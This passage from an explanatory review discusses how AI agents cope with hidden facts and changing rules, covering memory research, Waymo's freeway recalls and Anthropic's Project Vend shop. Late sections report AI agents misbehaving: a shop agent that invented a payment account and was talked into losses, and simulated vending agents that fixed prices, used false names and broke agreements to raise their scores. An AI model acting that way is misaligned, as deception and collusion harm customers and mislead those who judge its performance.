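Kumar and colleagues' hand-built belief has a similar weakness. Once the agent has searched a cupboard without finding the mug, the probability that the mug is there falls to zero, and the update rule would keep it at zero even if somebody later moved the mug into the cupboard.

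*EvoBelief* tries to solve this problem by recording the evidence for and against each rule. A rule has the form "if C holds and the agent does A, then Y follows". It can influence plans only after independent tests in separate episodes have supported it, so the event that first suggested it isn't enough. Counterexamples narrow the rule's scope, suspend it or retire it. In the grid world where the working key switches from blue to green, the agent dropped the old rule and recovered. Requiring independent tests guards against hasty generalizations but delays the use of correct new rules.

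An agent can also check a stored note just before using it. In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) give each note a short program that checks its assumptions against the live database. For example, a note on how to refund a customer might check that the account it names still exists. After databases and tools changed without notice, the system rejected all 537 notes that were no longer valid.

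The agent's success rate still fell from 80.7% to 70.6%, only slightly above the 68.9% of an agent that started every task from scratch. Rejecting an outdated note prevents a mistake, but the agent then has to find a new solution. Each success did cost 25.7% less with the notes than without memory.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) uses conventional learning agents instead of language models. The agent monitors its own prediction errors and, when it detects a change, discards old experience but keeps the part of its network that interprets observations. A similar method might help Pinductor, whose old recordings would otherwise count against a program that described the new rules correctly.

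### Whether stronger models need the help

The Belief-State Engine received only observations that GPT-4o could have received directly. It added a model of the sensor and some arithmetic, so its gain suggests that GPT-4o made poor use of the evidence it had. But Chattopadhayay and Halder tested only GPT-4o, and a newer model might do the arithmetic itself.

The best evidence on this question comes from studies that add the same component to several models. *EvoBelief* does this for its own system and for WorldEvolver, which *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) introduced. WorldEvolver also revises its account of the environment when predictions fail. The table shows how many percentage points each system gained over plain ReAct on simulated household tasks and school science experiments.

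| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoBelief, household | +32.8 | +29.9 |
| EvoBelief, science | +8.9 | +30.0 |
| WorldEvolver, household | +1.5 | +15.7 |
| WorldEvolver, science | −3.3 | +24.4 |

GPT-5.4, generally the more capable model, gained more in three of the four comparisons. One reason may be that stronger models write and use rules better. But GPT-5.4 also had more room to improve on the science tasks, where it started 14 points below Claude Haiku 4.5. The gains from lessons in *EvoEmpirBench* show no consistent pattern either. The two weaker models gained most in the maze, but GPT-4.1 gained most in the matching game.

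Six and colleagues also varied the model that wrote Pinductor's program. In the lava world, the win rate was 10% with Qwen3 14B, 83% with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 87% with Claude Opus 4.7. The method needs a fairly capable model, but extra capability beyond that added little. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus also played without Pinductor, so the comparison doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 would have won as often without it.

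A world model can make an agent perform worse. In the same *EvoBelief* experiments, a method that looks ahead with a fixed, pre-trained world model did worse than plain ReAct in all eight comparisons. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues in which even a perfect simulator didn't lead to better decisions, because agents often failed to use it when it would have helped or misread its results.

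GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 with general-purpose memory settings, which suggests that the strongest models need less specialised help. But the rules of those games stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show that such a model could do without a component that checks for outdated rules.

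## Agents at work outside the laboratory

Agents that do real work encounter hidden facts and rule changes without anyone arranging them. Their mistakes also matter more. GPT-6.2 Astra lost only time when an attempt on the simulated company network failed, but a driverless car's mistake on a freeway can kill someone. Public records of driverless cars and of small shops run by language models are detailed enough to show what went wrong, and sometimes why.

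### Driverless cars on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Engineers built its software only for driving, so it is not a general language agent. But a Waymo car still fits the definition of an agent, and it has to plan around things it can't see, such as a cyclist behind a van or what an oncoming driver intends to do.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

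| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The company did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The injury figure for human drivers includes an estimate of crashes people never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

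The reduction was especially large at intersections, where a driver has to guess what other drivers will do and may not see all of them. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with an expected 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, to 88, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. The intersection result is indirect evidence of good planning, since constant attention and quick reactions also prevent such crashes.

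An outside study found a smaller but still large difference. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo itself reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but its figures run to June 2026 and leave out crashes in which nobody was hurt.

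A record this long includes events that a test would almost certainly miss. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles has about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000 miles, but Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times. The record is still too short to compare deaths, though. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over this distance.

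Another limitation analysts have raised is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A map supplies many hidden facts before the journey starts, such as where the lanes run and which way traffic flows, but it helps less if someone has closed a lane since it was made.

The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where California's regulator intervened in November 2026. The crash statistics don't count cars that drive into a closed lane without hitting anything.

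### Why a closed lane is a change of rules

When a road crew closes a lane, a car can still drive in it as before, but the reward for doing so changes, as it did when the customers changed their minds. Driving there used to be a good way to make progress, and now it endangers the crew.

The crew marks the change with signs and cones, but these help only if the car's software recognises them. Otherwise, the car keeps following the old rule, much like the tiger agent that isn't told its sensor has failed.

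One could also treat the closure as a hidden fact under a fixed rule, because closed lanes are always forbidden and the car only has to find out which ones are closed. As with the broken sensor, this works if the designers anticipated the possibility. Waymo's engineers obviously knew that lanes close, so the difficulty was recognising closures and deciding how to respond.

### The freeway closures of 2026

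Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lists 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway construction zones in spring 2026. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

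Waymo says its cars entered the Bay Area construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better perception would address the first problem but wouldn't be enough for the second, because a car may have detected the cones and still driven between them. Singh and colleagues found the same distinction in command-line agents, some of which noticed a change and then responded badly.

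Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents and began installing new software on June 16. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked these zones above other freeway hazards, and slowed a car whenever it might be in one.

Slowing down has the same purpose as listening in the tiger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one lane in 1,000 is closed, and that the software reports a row of cones in 95% of closed lanes and 0.5% of open ones. After such a report, the probability that the lane is closed is

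0.001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.005)

or about 16%. A car that stopped dead on a freeway every time would usually be wrong, and could cause a crash. A car that carried on at full speed would be heading for a work crew about one time in six. Slowing down costs a little time, gives the sensors longer to settle the question and makes a wrong guess less dangerous.

Waymo also changed its operations so that it would learn more about planned closures beforehand and its remote staff could do more to help a car that entered one. When a closure is known before the journey, the car no longer depends entirely on spotting a sign at speed.

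Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), public rides followed on July 29, at first only in Phoenix.

### The same mistake after the update

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, citing new recall documents. On November 10, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

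The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding that the service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The department noted that they had done so after the restrictions and corrections that followed incidents in May.

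Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

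The June update didn't solve the problem, and the published counts don't show whether it helped because they cover only failures. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after the update and how many they handled correctly.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, but with only 11 incidents, this is weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry had a 20% chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 9% chance that none of the 11 would cause an injury.

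The incidents also came in clusters. Of the 24 in spring and autumn, 15 happened on three days, involving five, seven and three cars. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers differ from one another. A fleet could avoid repeated mistakes if the first car's mistake triggered a warning to the others quickly enough.

Officials can now send such warnings themselves. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-entry zone and notify the companies. Cars already inside must leave, and no others may enter. The cars then don't need to recognise anything by the roadside, but somebody has to send the message, and the power may not cover ordinary roadworks because it is meant for public safety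 incidents.

### Other temporary rules

Three more recalls involve short-lived changes in what a car should do. In each case, the car noticed something and went wrong afterwards.

| Situation | What the car did | What it needed to do |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with flashing red lights | Stopped, then set off before the lights went out | Keep to the temporary rule until it ended |
| Officer directing traffic | Obeyed, then lost sight of the officer and didn't stay stopped | Remember an instruction it could no longer see |
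| Flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed down but didn't always stop | Replace its plan instead of adjusting its speed |

The first case comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and the last from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the officer's case, which ended in a collision. This case is the clearest example of partial observability among the recalls, because the officer's signal still applied when something blocked the view. A car that acted only on its latest observation would respond incorrectly.

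The school bus problem also continued after Waymo updated the software in late 2025. Most of the known violations happened after the update, according to Claims Journal, so federal investigators are examining whether it worked. As with the freeway closures, fixing the software for a known situation didn't reliably prevent failures the next time it came up. This may be because no two closures or bus stops look quite alike, so engineers can't be sure that a fix works beyond the cases they studied.

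### A shop run by a language model

A shopkeeper has more time to think than a driver, but deals with people who may lie. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers through the office's messaging system. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

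The AI agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's Project Vend lost money. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*, the agent repeatedly set wrong prices, made up an account for receiving payments, and bought tungsten cubes that it sold at a loss. On April 1, it insisted that it could deliver goods in person while wearing a blazer.

Hidden facts and changing conditions explain few of these errors. The agent had ordered the cubes itself, so it could have known what they cost. The blazer error had nothing to do with planning. The payment account error was a more extreme form of what agents did in the laboratory when they filled gaps in their knowledge with assumptions.

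The agent couldn't observe its customers' intentions. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling the cubes. When a customer asks for a discount, the agent can't tell whether they are about to walk away or only seeing what it will agree to. It could still have protected itself with a simple rule, such as never selling below cost, which is safe whatever the customer intends.

In a shop this small, one bad decision can outweigh many good ones. In a hypothetical case, an agent that buys 20 cubes for $50 each and sells them for $35 each loses $300. At a profit of 50 cents a can, it would have to sell 600 cans of drink to earn that back. The shop's balance is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent handled its everyday decisions.

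### From losses to profits

The second phase went better, and weeks that ended in a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic added machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. According to *Project Vend*, a summary of this phase, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and the agent received a customer database and a better view of its stock. Anthropic also added two other agents, one that acted as chief executive and one that made merchandise.

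Some of these additions made hidden facts visible. An agent with a record of its stock and its customers doesn't have to remember what it has left or what it promised each customer. This may be why the results improved, but the newer models or the extra supervision could also explain it. Anthropic says it kept adjusting the system throughout and that there is no clear boundary between the two phases. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would have separated the causes.

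A business can also have profitable weeks and still be small. The summary of the second phase mentions a quarterly target of $15,000 and, at one point, progress of $2,649.20 towards it. The Decoder adds that the agent could still be manipulated and made legal errors. Better records can't correct these mistakes, because an agent can have all the facts and still fail to recognise that a request is unwise or unlawful.

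Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy, but people at Andon Labs could restock the machines and help with orders for a fee. A person placing an order may catch an absurd quantity, which would make the agent's results look better than its decisions were. The customers were also unusual, since staff at an AI company are probably more likely than other people to try to trick the agent, and more forgiving when it fails.

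In April 2026, Andon Labs moved to a harder setting by opening a shop on a San Francisco street with an AI manager, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. The manager runs mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike an office refrigerator, the shop has rent to pay and customers who don't work in the same building.

### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs also built a simulated version, in which every model can face the same conditions several times. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

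An agent can learn whether a supplier is reliable only by ordering from it. Suppose one supplier sells cans for $1.00 and always delivers, while another charges $0.80 but keeps the money and sends nothing 30% of the time. The second supplier's cans really cost $0.80 ÷ 0.70, or about $1.14 each. An agent that places five orders with this supplier has a 17% chance of seeing no failures, and would reasonably conclude that it had found a bargain. Small trial orders limit the agent's losses while it learns how reliable the supplier is.

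A supplier that was honest for six months and then began to cheat would be an unannounced change. But an agent that missed such a change could end with the same balance as one that chose poor products or set bad prices. One could separate these causes by running the same year with honest suppliers and punctual deliveries and comparing the balances.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was well ahead of the other models. All of them fell far short of $63,000.

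By summer 2026, Andon Labs had newer models competing. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same busy street for a simulated year and could exchange emails under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for a good strategy, but the comparison is rough because the estimate was for a machine without these rivals.

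The models soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. A rival that kept to the agreement could detect this change in conditions only by checking GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Money also has a weakness as a measure of planning, because an agent can raise its score by fixing prices, which would be illegal in a real business.

### Finding the cause of a failure at work

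Agents that write software, answer customers or trade also work with hidden facts and changing conditions. The survey of MCP servers found that the tools they use change often. When such an agent fails, the best way to learn whether missing information caused the failure is to supply the missing fact and run the agent again, as Singh and colleagues did.

This method works well for software because a team can save the files, permissions and tool versions as they were when the agent started. The team should run the agent several times with the missing fact and several times without it, since a language model may succeed on a second attempt by chance.

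A conversation with a customer is harder to repeat, because the customer remembers the first one. But a company can randomly assign customers to the agent or to human staff, which provides the control group that Project Vend lacked. The company should also count the errors that staff correct before they reach anyone. If staff catch nine out of ten mistakes, 10 published incidents mean the agent made about 100 mistakes, which an outsider cannot tell from the incidents alone.

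Luck dominates short trading records, so they are weak evidence of skill even though every decision ends in a profit or a loss. An agent with no skill whose holdings typically move by 3% a day has about a 27% chance of being up by 10% or more after 30 trading days. If six such agents trade independently, the chance that at least one does this well is about 85%, and the winner is the one most likely to attract attention.

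Replaying old prices gives a trading agent more practice, but a language model's training data may show how those markets moved. The replay is also realistic only if the agent's orders are too small to have affected prices. A fairer test would run two copies of the agent on live prices without real money, give news to only one of them, and compare their decisions over many months.
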